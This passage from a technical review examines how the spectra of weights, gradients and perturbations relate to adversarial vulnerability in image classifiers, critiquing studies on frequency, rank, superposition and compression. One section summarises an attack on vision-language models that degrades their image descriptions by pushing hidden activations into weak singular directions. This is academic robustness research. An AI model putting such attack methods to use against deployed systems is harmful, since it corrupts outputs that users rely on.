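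Across the networks, robustness rose with the share of the perturbation that lay between 28 and 56 cycles per image, a range that matters for human object recognition. The rank correlation was 0.98. The correlation was also positive below 3.5 cycles, at 0.87, but it was −0.81 between 56 and 112 cycles and −0.67 between 7 and 14. Robustness therefore didn't rise steadily as the perturbations moved to lower frequencies.

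They then trained new networks to rely on particular frequencies. In 30 or 50 per cent of the training images, they scrambled the phases of all waves outside a chosen range, which destroys the shapes those waves form but keeps their strength. The perturbation spectra moved towards the chosen ranges, as intended. The effects on robustness were very different from what the correlations suggested:

| Frequencies left intact | Effect on robustness |
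|---|---|
| 28 to 56 cycles per image | Lower than normal training |
| Low frequencies only | Unchanged or slightly higher |
| Both ranges, in different images | Lower than normal training |

The low-frequency networks changed which frequencies they relied on far more than the brain-matched networks did, but gained less robustness. Shao and colleagues conclude that this shift is mostly a by-product of learning different features. A network can rely on the right range of frequencies and still use fragile patterns within it.

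Perturbation spectra should also be compared with a random baseline. Shao and colleagues add up the power of all waves with the same frequency, whatever their orientation, and there are many more fine waves than coarse ones. On a 224-by-224 grid, the range from 56 to 112 cycles contains about 59 per cent of all waves, while the range below 3.5 contains less than 0.1 per cent. Random noise would therefore have most of its power at high frequencies too. This doesn't affect comparisons between networks, but the rise towards high frequencies in all their networks isn't by itself evidence of a preference for fine detail.

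### Weak directions of the weights

The weights need not be small along a direction in which the data hardly vary. The frozen weights are an example. In a layer with 512 units and 2,856 unused input directions, the frozen part alone is a random matrix with singular values between about 0.56 and 1.37. The sensitivity that Melamed and colleagues describe would therefore come from something like the random bulk of the spectrum, not from its smallest singular values.

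Moving an input along a layer's last right singular vector, vₙ, has almost no effect on the layer's output if the singular value σₙ is close to zero. Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, used this to make the reverse of an ordinary adversarial image, in which a small change has a large effect on the network's output. They moved an MNIST zero by a length of 20 along the last singular vector, which is a large change because no MNIST image can be longer than 28. The network still classified the result as a zero with a confidence of 0.999. After they clipped the pixels to the permitted range, which changes the direction somewhat, the confidence was 0.916.

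Singh and colleagues nevertheless link small singular values to ordinary adversarial examples through the condition number, σ₁/σₙ, which bounds the relative change in a layer's output for a given relative change in its input. But σ₁ limits how far a perturbation of a given length can move the output, and lowering σₙ raises the condition number without raising σ₁. The ratio can therefore be misleading, as their own measurements show. Adversarial training raised the largest condition number in their convolutional MNIST network from 17.6 to 121.8, while accuracy against fast gradient sign method attacks at ε = 0.3 rose from 2.4 to 87.3 per cent.

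### Hidden representations in the bottom subspace

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* seems to contradict this, because it identifies the bottom singular directions as a source of vulnerability. Vision-language models give text answers to questions about images. The study tested attacks on three of them (Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3), using 100 ImageNet images for each, and measured each attack by how much it changed the model's description of the image.

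The key measurement is the share of a hidden vector's squared length that lies along the last k right singular vectors of the layer it enters, averaged over all the vectors. For k = 10, an existing attack that makes the hidden vectors differ from their original values raised this share in some feed-forward layers, while the share along the top ten directions stayed the same or fell. Attention layers didn't show this pattern.

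The study then introduced an attack designed to increase the share along the bottom directions. This attack changed the descriptions more than six other attacks did, with the clearest advantage on Qwen2.5-VL and a very small one on Gemma 3. On Qwen2.5-VL, steering the hidden vectors towards the top directions did little damage.

This doesn't contradict the calculation for vₙ, because h is the whole hidden vector, not the change that the attack makes to it. In the first section's example, the layer has singular values 3, 1 and 0.1. If the clean hidden vector is v₁ and the attack turns it into v₃, the vector then lies entirely along the weakest direction, and the length of the layer's output falls from 3 to 0.1. The change is v₃ − v₁, which has equally large components along the strongest and weakest directions. Nearly all of its effect on the output comes from removing v₁. Adding v₃ to the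 clean vector without removing v₁ would change the output by only 0.1.

An attack can therefore do harm by moving information into directions that the next layer suppresses, even when the pixel perturbation itself lies along directions to which the whole network is sensitive. The study doesn't measure how the change in h divides between top and bottom directions, so we can't tell how much of the damage comes from losing the strong components. But top-directed attacks are weak, which suggests that moving information into suppressed directions harms these models more than amplifying certain directions does, at least with this attack method.

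The evidence that near-zero singular values make some models more vulnerable than others is weaker. The study measures the share of weight matrices whose smallest singular value is below 0.001, which is 24.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL, 27.7 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and 12.2 per cent for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 has both the lowest share and the least extra damage. But the study attributes Qwen2.5-VL's especially large damage to its having the highest share, when LLaVA-1.5's share is higher. The measure also doesn't count how many singular values below 0.001 each matrix has.

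### The rank of a single perturbation

"Low-rank" can also describe a single perturbation. A perturbation is a vector of pixel changes, but we can also arrange the changes in one colour channel in the rows and columns of the image, which gives a matrix with its own singular values. For a 2-by-2 image, the perturbation (1, −1, −1, 1) becomes the checkerboard [1 −1; −1 1], which has rank one, while (1, 0, 0, 1) becomes [1 0; 0 1], which has rank two. Each perturbation is still one direction in pixel space, and the rank of its matrix doesn't depend on any classifier.

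*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* switches between the two meanings. Its proof, covered earlier, shows that each gradient step lies in the span of the class gradients, but its experiments compare the singular values of the pixel matrix before and after an attack. About 70 per cent of the relative changes in these values were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80 per cent on a data set of bird photographs. These figures don't test the proof, because even a single class gradient can have full rank when arranged as a pixel matrix.

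Changes in an image's singular values also don't reliably measure the perturbation's rank. Rotating the matrix [3 0; 0 1] by a small angle leaves its singular values at 3 and 1, but the difference between the original and rotated matrices has rank two. A full-rank perturbation can therefore leave every singular value of an image unchanged.

A better test is to restrict the perturbation's rank and see whether the attack still works. *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) limits the rank by writing each channel of the perturbation as the product of two thin matrices, and runs the attack on those matrices. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images whose predicted class stayed the same, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The nuclear norm in the last two columns is the sum of the perturbation's singular values.

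| Rank, as a share of the maximum | Standard network, equal l2 norm | Robust network, equal l2 norm | Standard network, equal nuclear norm | Robust network, equal nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0% | 75.2% | 0.2% | 50.8% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 71.7% | 0.1% | 65.1% |
| 100% (ordinary PGD) | 1.8% | 69.8% | 1.8% | 69.8% |

At equal l2 norm, a perturbation with a tenth of the maximum rank is nearly as effective as an unrestricted one. Savostianova and colleagues got essentially the same results by running ordinary PGD and keeping only the largest singular values of the perturbation. Ordinary perturbations thus contain a low-rank part that can produce most of their effect.

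The large advantage at equal nuclear norm is less informative, because a low-rank perturbation can then have a larger l2 norm than a full-rank one. If the non-zero singular values within each perturbation were equal, a rank-3 perturbation of a 32-by-32 channel would have 3.3 times the l2 norm of a full-rank one.

Savostianova and colleagues treat the singular values as a kind of frequency profile, but low rank doesn't imply low frequency. For a wave whose phase at row r and column c is ar + bc,

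cos(ar + bc) = cos(ar) cos(bc) − sin(ar) sin(bc)

Each term on the right is the product of a pattern down the rows and a pattern across the columns, so the wave has rank at most two, whatever its frequency. All of Tsuzuku and Sato's single-wave perturbations are therefore low-rank in this sense.

In photographs, rank and frequency tend to be correlated. Jere and colleagues kept only the largest singular values of each colour channel, which usually blurs the picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 needed about 100 of the 224 singular values to approach its full accuracy on ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks needed fewer and were more than 20 percentage points more accurate on some low-rank images, but were less accurate on the originals. These experiments show which parts of an image a network uses to recognize it, but they don't measure the rank of the perturbations that fool it.

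## Are the vulnerable directions the ones the classifier uses to classify?

Photographs vary along the medium-frequency waves that fool networks most easily, so the directions that fool a classifier may also help it to classify. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that they are the same directions. If they are right, removing a network's vulnerability would also reduce its accuracy.

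### Accuracy and vulnerability in one subspace

Jetley and colleagues first looked for directions specific to each class. For each class, they used DeepFool to move images of other classes to the class boundary, measured the boundary's curvature there and averaged the results. Moving an image along the most curved directions strongly changed the score of that class. In a CIFAR-10 network, for example, adding a faint diamond pattern to an image of a deer made the network classify it as a frog, and the pattern had much the same effect on other images. Subtracting the pattern also raised the frog score. Moving along the flattest directions had almost no effect on the score of any class.

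They then tested whether the network relies on the curved directions to classify ordinary images. They projected images onto the span of these directions, which discards everything else, and measured accuracy. In many cases, a fairly small number of directions recovered most of the network's accuracy on both training and test images. The flattest directions were far less useful.

Attacks tended to perturb images along the directions the classifier uses to classify. Jetley and colleagues measured how much of each perturbation's length lay in each subspace, for DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and universal perturbations. The subspaces that held more of the perturbations also gave higher accuracy.

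A simpler construction that doesn't use curvature gave the same result. It stacks the DeepFool perturbations of many images into a matrix and orders the matrix's singular vectors by singular value. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, keeping more of the leading vectors raised accuracy quickly, while starting from the trailing ones raised it slowly.

Finally, Jetley and colleagues ran DeepFool again, confining it to one subspace at a time. It found short perturbations only in subspaces that also preserved a recognizable picture of the object. They conclude that accuracy and vulnerability rise together, so a defence that discards the vulnerable directions must lower accuracy and leave the network open to attack along the directions that remain.

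They tested the conclusion on AlexNet with 2,000 ImageNet images by shrinking each image and enlarging it again before classification, which removes fine detail. The last three columns give fooling rates for perturbations computed on the original network and then lengthened:

| Width after shrinking | Clean accuracy | Mean length of perturbation | Original length | 3 times as long | 10 times as long |
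|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (unchanged) | 57.75% | 64.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 53.2 | 32.75% | 88.95% | 97.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 38.0 | 41.65% | 59.95% | 88.30% |

Shrinking the images seems to protect the network, but a longer perturbation restores most of the fooling rate. Even at ten times its original length, the perturbation is only about 2 per cent as long as an image. An attack designed for the shrunken images did not need a longer perturbation.

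Judging by the same figures, the overlap seems to be only partial. Shrinking to 100 pixels removed about two thirds of the perturbations' squared length, whereas it would have removed about 81 per cent of a random perturbation's. Accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points. DeepFool's perturbations therefore contain more of the coarse patterns on which most of the accuracy depends than random perturbations do, but most of their squared length is in finer detail that contributes much less to accuracy.

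### Does a shared subspace mean a shared cause?

The two curves can rise together for an uninteresting reason, as a linear classifier illustrates. Suppose an image has two pixels. The first is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second is always 0. A classifier with weights (1, 3) gets every image right. Projecting the images onto the direction (1, 3) leaves their scores unchanged, so this one direction is enough for full accuracy. Projecting them onto the perpendicular direction makes every score 0, so the classifier can no longer separate the classes. The shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary also lies along (1, 3), with a length of 0.32.

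This classifier would pass the test of Jetley and colleagues perfectly. Yet nine tenths of the perturbation's squared length is in the second pixel, which contains no information about the class. Setting that pixel's weight to zero would keep every answer correct and raise the length of the shortest perturbation to 1. The test itself produces some of the agreement between the curves, because DeepFool follows the same gradients that determine the classifier's decisions to first order.

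Another of their measurements is harder to dismiss. On MNIST and CIFAR, the subspaces that allowed short perturbations also held a large part of the images' own length. In the two-pixel example, by contrast, only a tenth of an image's squared length lies along the vulnerable direction. Real gradients therefore probably align better with the images than (1, 3) does. However, photographs have most of their length in coarse patterns, whether or not those patterns separate the classes.

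Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested the cause more directly by changing the training data. They began with synthetic data in 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the two classes. In a dense network with ten hidden layers, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 for perturbations perpendicular to it. Given these distances, the linear approximation would put about 96 per cent of the shortest perturbation's squared length along the informative direction, compared with 10 per cent in the two-pixel example.

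Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the distance to image classifiers' decision boundaries separately in different frequency bands. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a LeNet on MNIST had nearby boundaries at low frequencies and distant ones at high frequencies. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in all the images and trained new networks, the pattern largely reversed, so the architecture alone can't explain it.

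On CIFAR-10, where the distances were more even, removing the high frequencies from the training images made the network much less sensitive to those frequencies, with a test accuracy of 89.67 per cent. Continuing to train an existing network on the filtered images had a similar effect. This is good evidence that networks become vulnerable in a frequency band because they learn from it. But a band contains many directions, and a network can learn something useful from it while also responding to patterns in it that carry no information.

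### Reading the directions from the weights

If a classifier's vulnerable directions are the ones it has learned to use, it may be possible to find them in its weights. This is hard for a ReLU network because the active units change from image to image. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem by replacing the ReLU. Their bilinear layer applies two weight matrices to the same input and multiplies the two results entry by entry. With no biases and only linear maps before and after this layer, the score of each class is exactly quadratic in the image:

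score = xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Here each class has its own symmetric matrix Q, computed from the weights, with eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors v. For example, if the score is x₁x₂, Q has an eigenvalue of 1/2 along (1, 1) and −1/2 along (1, −1), so the score is high when the two pixels agree and low when they differ.

The input gradient follows directly:

g = 2λ₁(v₁·x) v₁ + 2λ₂(v₂·x) v₂ + …

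The gradient at every image is a combination of the same eigenvectors, and only the coefficients depend on the image. A ReLU network has a separate affine map in each linear region, so no single set of eigenvectors gives the score everywhere. The formula would also fail with a second bilinear layer, because the score would then have degree four in the pixels.

Pearce and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues per class were far from zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. The leading eigenvectors looked like digit strokes or garment edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Leading eigenvectors from different training runs had an alignment of 0.8 to 0.9, so they depend mostly on the data rather than the random starting weights.

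The quadratic formula also produces the symmetry that Jetley and colleagues saw in ordinary networks. Moving an image a distance s along v₁ changes the first term to λ₁(v₁·x + s)², which eventually rises in both directions if λ₁ is positive. Jetley and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks learn something similar because a bird can be darker or lighter than the sky behind it.

Pearce and colleagues tried to fool the network with perturbations built from the ten leading positive eigenvectors of several digits. These eigenvectors overlap, so adding one to an image would also activate others. To avoid this, the researchers used the pseudoinverse of the matrix of eigenvectors, which gives a perturbation that has an inner product of 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others. The resulting perturbations no longer looked like digits. They lowered accuracy on test images more than the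 same pixel values in random order did, and they shifted the network's answers towards the chosen digit.

These attacks show that weights alone can reveal some vulnerable directions. But a shuffled perturbation is an easy baseline to beat, and the study doesn't measure whether ordinary attacks such as PGD follow the same eigenvectors. One attack changed only pixels near the border that are active in less than 1 per cent of images. It worked on a network trained without regularization. That network had overfitted to those pixels, so the vulnerability didn't come from a pattern that helps to classify new images.

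In *Singular Value Representation*, Meller and Berkouk (2023) leave out the nonlinearity when analyzing ReLU networks. They draw a graph in which each singular direction of each layer is a node. The strength of the link between two nodes in successive layers is the squared alignment between the first layer's output direction and the second layer's input direction. In a layer with 40 units, random directions would have an average squared alignment of 1/40.

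In a small dense network trained on MNIST, the directions with large singular values were strongly linked across layers, while the rest looked randomly connected. Deleting the rest didn't measurably change the network's accuracy of 94 per cent. In four VGG networks trained on ImageNet, a chain of strongly linked leading directions ran through several successive layers and responded to the outline of the main object.

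Meller and Berkouk did not test adversarial perturbations, but their chain might help explain why IntriUAP worked so much better on VGG networks than on GoogLeNet or ResNet-152. IntriUAP looks for one perturbation that excites the leading singular vectors of all layers. If the leading directions of successive layers match, a perturbation that excites one layer's direction will tend to excite the next layer's too.

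### Three explanations and their spectra

Even if attacks and classification use the same directions, it remains unclear why a tiny change along them has such a large effect. Three explanations make different predictions about the weights and gradients:

| Explanation | Where the sensitivity comes from | What the spectra should show |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile features | Patterns that predict the class but are faint in the images | High gain where the classes differ slightly; deleting these directions lowers accuracy |
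| Superposition | Features that have to share directions | Strong overlap between features, not necessarily any outliers |
| Useless components | Parts of the gradient with no information about the class | High gain in directions unrelated to the class; deleting these directions costs nothing |

Ilyas and colleagues proposed the first explanation in 2019. In the two-pixel example, it would apply if the second pixel were +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other instead of always 0. The weight of 3 would then reflect a real difference between the classes, but a change of 0.2 would reverse that difference. Gorton and Lewis (2025) summarize the main evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. The network classified ordinary images correctly.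 The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict the class in real images, even though people see only noise. This result fits the accuracy curves of Jetley and colleagues, but it doesn't show how much of each perturbation is predictive.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Their directions can't all be perpendicular, so raising one feature slightly changes others. An attacker can raise many unrelated features a little, and their small effects on one target add up. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in a small network, but draws only tentative conclusions about how far this explains vulnerability in real networks.

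Gorton and Lewis measure superposition by the squared Frobenius norm of the weights divided by the number of hidden dimensions, which is the average squared singular value. With 100 features of length one in 20 dimensions, the squared singular values add up to 100. If the features are spread as evenly as possible, each of the 20 squared singular values is 5, so there are no outliers. The typical alignment between two features is still about 0.2. For features of equal length, the spectrum determines the total squared overlap but not which features overlap, which an attacker needs to know.

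In these toy networks, adversarial training reduced superposition. For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a model that reconstructs a layer's activity from a few learned directions. It reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than that of a standard one. They take this as a sign of less superposition and see no other likely explanation, but robust training might also concentrate a layer's activity in fewer dimensions, which would make it easier to reconstruct.

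*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) looked for the effect in adversarial attacks. In a linear toy network, PGD perturbations had an alignment of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction the paper's theory predicted. But that direction is the gradient of the margin, which an l2 attack would follow in any linear network. The control experiment is more convincing. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts found a perturbation that changed the network's answer while leaving the correct answer the same.

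They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. The model computes each class's score from this layer using a separate vector of weights. If an attack moves the layer's activity straight from the source class's vector towards the target's, the overlaps between vectors predict how all the other scores will change. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual changes. The last column is a rough baseline, the average correlation expected if the class vectors are evenly spread and the attack moves the activity in a random direction that favours the target.

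| Data set | Dimensions of the layer | Measured correlation | Rough baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

Geometry alone therefore accounts for much of the value for two dimensions, but the CIFAR-100 values are well above the baseline. Strong weight decay had a similar effect to a narrow layer. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 in a CIFAR-10 network reduced the number of principal components that carry 95 per cent of the representation's variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations show that overlap affects what an attack does to the other classes, but not that it makes the perturbation shorter. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

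### Why robust gradients look like the object

Pictures of gradients give the third explanation some support. The input gradient of a standard classifier usually looks like noise, while that of an adversarially trained one often shows the object. But these pictures can be misleading. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of a standard classifier can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes each score's gradient but not the probabilities. The gradient of the margin also stays the same, so the change has no effect on an attack that follows that gradient.

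Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain the difference between standard and robust networks in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* by splitting the gradient into two parts. One lies along directions in which an image can change and remain plausible, and the other is perpendicular to those directions. They prove that, for very small random noise, the perpendicular part's share of the gradient's squared length equals perpendicular noise's share of the output's mean squared change. This share is 90 per cent in the two-pixel example.

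Robust training penalizes sensitivity in all directions equally, but the ordinary training loss rewards sensitivity only where it helps separate the training images. In the example, a gradient penalty would remove the weight on the second pixel, which does not improve accuracy, and keep much of the weight on the first. Srinivas and colleagues also prove that an ideal classifier's gradient is zero in parts of the image that are unrelated to the class, such as the background when it is independent of the label. They propose that a gradient looks like the object when it is confined to the informative part. In their experiments, networks trained with PGD, random noise or a gradient penalty were less sensitive to implausible changes than to plausible ones, and this difference in sensitivity correlated well with how closely the networks' gradients resembled those of an image generator.

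*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measures the visual difference more simply, by correlating the size of the gradient at each pixel with the edges in the image. The correlation was +0.56 for robust networks and −0.45 for standard ones, whose gradients were largest in flat regions. Training a network to align its class gradients with edges made it more robust, so the visual structure is not just a by-product of robustness.

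The experiment with mislabelled images shows that a gradient that looks like noise can still be useful. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers another reading, in which the set of inputs that a network accepts as examples of a concept has far too many dimensions and consists mostly of images that look like noise to people. The paper finds that this set has fewer dimensions in more robust networks.

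Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Roth and colleagues' seven-layer network by about ten percentage points. If useless components were the whole explanation, removing them would not have lowered accuracy. Some of the loss may come from suppressing more than necessary, but a loss also follows from the other two explanations, because a robust network would have to either stop using faint patterns that help it classify or represent fewer features.

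## Does a low-rank classifier become easier to fool?

Low-rank layers respond to only a few directions of their input, which could help robustness if robust networks have to represent fewer features. They also save memory, since a 512-by-512 layer of rank 64 needs about 73 per cent fewer numbers when stored as a product of smaller matrices. But when a layer loses most of its directions, the rest may become stronger to compensate, and a perturbation along one of those would then have a larger effect.

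The stable rank, ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖₂², can't exceed the rank, so if the rank falls to k while the Frobenius norm stays the same, the spectral norm must be at least ‖W‖_F/√k. In practice the Frobenius norm may change too, and whether it does explains much of the disagreement about compression and robustness.

### A bound for one layer

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, by Barsbey and colleagues, gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of a layer with h inputs and h outputs:

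‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) × (√h/k) × ‖W‖_F

Here k is the number of singular values that count as dominant, and ε is the share of the sum of all singular values that lies outside those k. The spread β measures how unequal the dominant ones are, with σₖ = (1 − β)σ₁, so β is 0 if they are all equal. An appendix adds a lower bound, ‖W‖_F √((1 − hε²)/k). The table applies both to 100-by-100 matrices:

| Non-zero singular values | Frobenius norm | Lower bound | Spectral norm | Upper bound |
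|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal to 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 equal to 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8, 4, 4 and 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 100 |
| 4 equal to 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The upper bound of 25 in the second row is useless, because the spectral norm cannot exceed the Frobenius norm, which is 10. The bound becomes loose when the proof replaces the sum of the singular values with √h ‖W‖_F. The two are equal only if all h singular values are equal, which is the opposite of low rank. With only k non-zero singular values, the proof could use √k ‖W‖_F instead, and the bound in the second row would be exactly 5.

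This weakens the argument, because an upper bound that rises as the rank falls allows a larger spectral norm but doesn't imply one. The lower bound does imply a larger norm, but only if ε is below 1/√h, which is 0.1 for these matrices. In a layer with a large random bulk, the small singular values usually make up much more than a tenth of the sum. So the lower bound is informative for layers forced to be low-rank, but not for most ordinary trained layers.

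### From one layer to a network

For a whole network, the looseness multiplies. Three layers like the one in the second row have a product of spectral norms of 125, but the product of their upper bounds is 15,625. Even the 125 assumes that the layers' leading directions match, which they generally don't. Barsbey and colleagues therefore multiply the bound by an alignment term for each pair of neighbouring layers:

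A = max over D of ‖√S₂ V₂ᵀ D U₁ √S₁‖₂ / √(‖W₂‖₂ ‖W₁‖₂) + R

U₁ and S₁ contain the k leading output directions and singular values of the earlier layer, and V₂ and S₂ contain the k leading input directions and singular values of the later layer. D ranges over all patterns of active ReLU units. The remainder R accounts for the other singular values and shrinks to zero as they do.

The crossed layers from the earlier example each have singular values 4 and 0.5. With k = 1, their leading directions are perpendicular, so the first part of A is zero, but R is 2√(0.5/4) + 0.5/4, or about 0.83. The correction therefore lowers the bound on the product's norm from 16 to 13.3, while the true value is 2. It lowers the bound substantially only if the remaining singular values are very close to zero.

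The network bound can still rank networks by robustness. Barsbey and colleagues varied the rank of two 300-unit hidden layers in networks that classified MNIST digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. The bound correlated at 0.947 with the increase in loss under attack, although it was about ten times too large. Since they varied only the rank, any quantity that changes steadily with rank would probably correlate well too. The layers' norms rose as the rank fell, but the alignment terms showed no consistent trend. A separate experiment gives better evidence that alignment matters, because penalizing the overlap between neighbouring layers' leading directions made compressible networks more robust.

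### Training networks to be low-rank

Barsbey and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They added a nuclear norm penalty to concentrate the first layer's spectrum, and rescaled the layer at every step to keep its Frobenius norm constant. Accuracy under attack fell sharply as they increased the penalty. They then trained a dense network with four hidden layers of 2,000 units on CIFAR-10, fixing the rank by factorizing the weight matrices. Robust accuracy, the accuracy on perturbed images, fell as they lowered the rank. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy also fell, so worse classification in general doesn't fully explain the loss of robustness.

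Rescaling the weights causes part of this result, because restoring the Frobenius norm after the small singular values shrink makes the large ones larger. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 is a fairer test because it used ordinary weight decay instead of rescaling. Its robust accuracy also fell as its rank fell, and the same happened with VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and a wide ResNet on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The attack was AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with an l2 limit of 0.125.

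These low-rank results appear only as graphs. The exact figures are for a related kind of compression, neuron sparsity, in which a few rows of the weight matrix hold most of the weight. This raises the largest row sum of absolute weights, which is the most that a layer can amplify an l∞ perturbation. The table shows two transformers that Barsbey and colleagues took from ImageNet and trained further with a penalty that favours neuron sparsity:

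| Strength of the penalty | ViT on CIFAR-10, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin on SVHN, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin transformer gives the clearer result. The strongest penalty cost it 1.4 percentage points of clean accuracy but 30 points of robust accuracy.

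### Which directions the attacks use

Barsbey and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, each with one hidden layer of 400 units, and applied a nuclear norm penalty to one of them. They attacked 100 images and measured each perturbation's alignment with the first 20 right singular vectors of the hidden layer's weights. The perturbations concentrated on a few strong directions in the penalized network but used all 20 in the ordinary one. Even a concentrated perturbation can involve directions beyond the first few; one aligned mainly with v₁, v₄ and v₁₄.

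The input gradient weights each direction by its singular value, so we would expect some of this concentration whether or not the network is easier to fool. Better evidence is that a perturbation changed the hidden values by a larger fraction of their original length in the penalized network than in the ordinary one.

An attacker doesn't need the gradient to find these directions. On one image, PGD settled close to v₁ within six steps, while NES, an attack that uses only the class scores, took about 200 steps. NES tries random perturbations and averages them, giving more weight to those that raise the loss most. Perturbations with even a slight component along a strong direction therefore pull the average towards it.

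### Do the effects persist?

Adversarial training made all the networks more robust, but low-rank ones were still less robust than others trained the same way. The weakness can also carry over to a new task, at least with neuron sparsity. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, then retrained only the final layer on CIFAR-10. The networks with greater neuron sparsity were less robust on the new task as well.

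If a few directions in the weights are unusually strong, a single perturbation should fool the network on many images. Barsbey and colleagues tested this in dense networks by changing neuron sparsity and Frobenius norm separately. Increasing neuron sparsity at a fixed Frobenius norm made the networks more vulnerable to both image-specific and universal perturbations. Increasing the Frobenius norm without a sparsity penalty made them more vulnerable only to image-specific ones. They also found that ResNet-18s trained against universal perturbations had a much smaller spread among their dominant rows than those trained against ordinary ones. All of these networks varied in neuron sparsity, so the effect of low rank on vulnerability to universal perturbations remains untested.

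Because these dense networks have no biases, doubling all the weights of a trained network would multiply every score by the same factor. The network's answers would stay the same, and so would the perturbations that change them. A larger Frobenius norm can therefore do harm only by changing what the network learns.

### Why earlier work found the opposite

Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) reached a much more favourable conclusion about low rank in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*. They measured rank by dividing the nuclear norm by the Frobenius norm, which gives √k when the k nonzero singular values are equal. Adversarial training lowered this ratio in a small MNIST network, most clearly in the first layer, so robust networks can have low-rank weights.

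They then tried to make networks robust by penalizing the nuclear norm and the sum of the absolute weights. Attacks with an l∞ limit of 0.05 fooled the ordinary networks on almost every image they had classified correctly. The penalties reduced this share substantially, though less than adversarial training did. In a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, strengthening the nuclear norm penalty on the second layer reduced the share further, but clean accuracy dropped from 90.4 to 84.0 per cent at the strongest setting, below the 86.4 per cent of PGD training.

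These gains could come from lower rank, smaller weights or both. A nuclear norm penalty lowers all the singular values, and Langenberg and colleagues describe nothing that would keep the Frobenius norm constant. Weak attacks are a less serious concern, because one of the three attacks was PGD with 20 steps, a reasonable test for networks this small.

Their theorem suggests that removing directions can improve robustness by itself. If all the images lie in a subspace and we project a linear classifier's weights onto it, accuracy stays the same, and robustness to l∞ attacks can't get worse as long as the projection doesn't raise the sum of the absolute weights. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, projection sets the useless second weight to zero. Keeping the Frobenius norm constant would also raise the first weight to about 3.2, but the shortest perturbation that flips the answer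 would still have length 1, because the score grows along with the weight.

Mild compression may improve robustness for similar reasons, while stronger compression reduces it. Barsbey and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty for neuron sparsity, which also shrinks the weights, made a ResNet-18 slightly more robust at low strengths and less robust at higher ones. A version designed to be unaffected by scale also produced a slight initial gain, so smaller weights can't be the only reason. Langenberg and colleagues describe a similar turning point in a 2018 study of sparse networks by Guo and colleagues.

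They also cite evidence from Sanyal, Kanade and Torr (2018) that networks become more robust when training encourages their hidden representations to be low-rank. This differs from having low-rank weights, because similar images can produce activity in only a few dimensions even in a layer whose weight matrix has full rank.

### Keeping the remaining singular values equal

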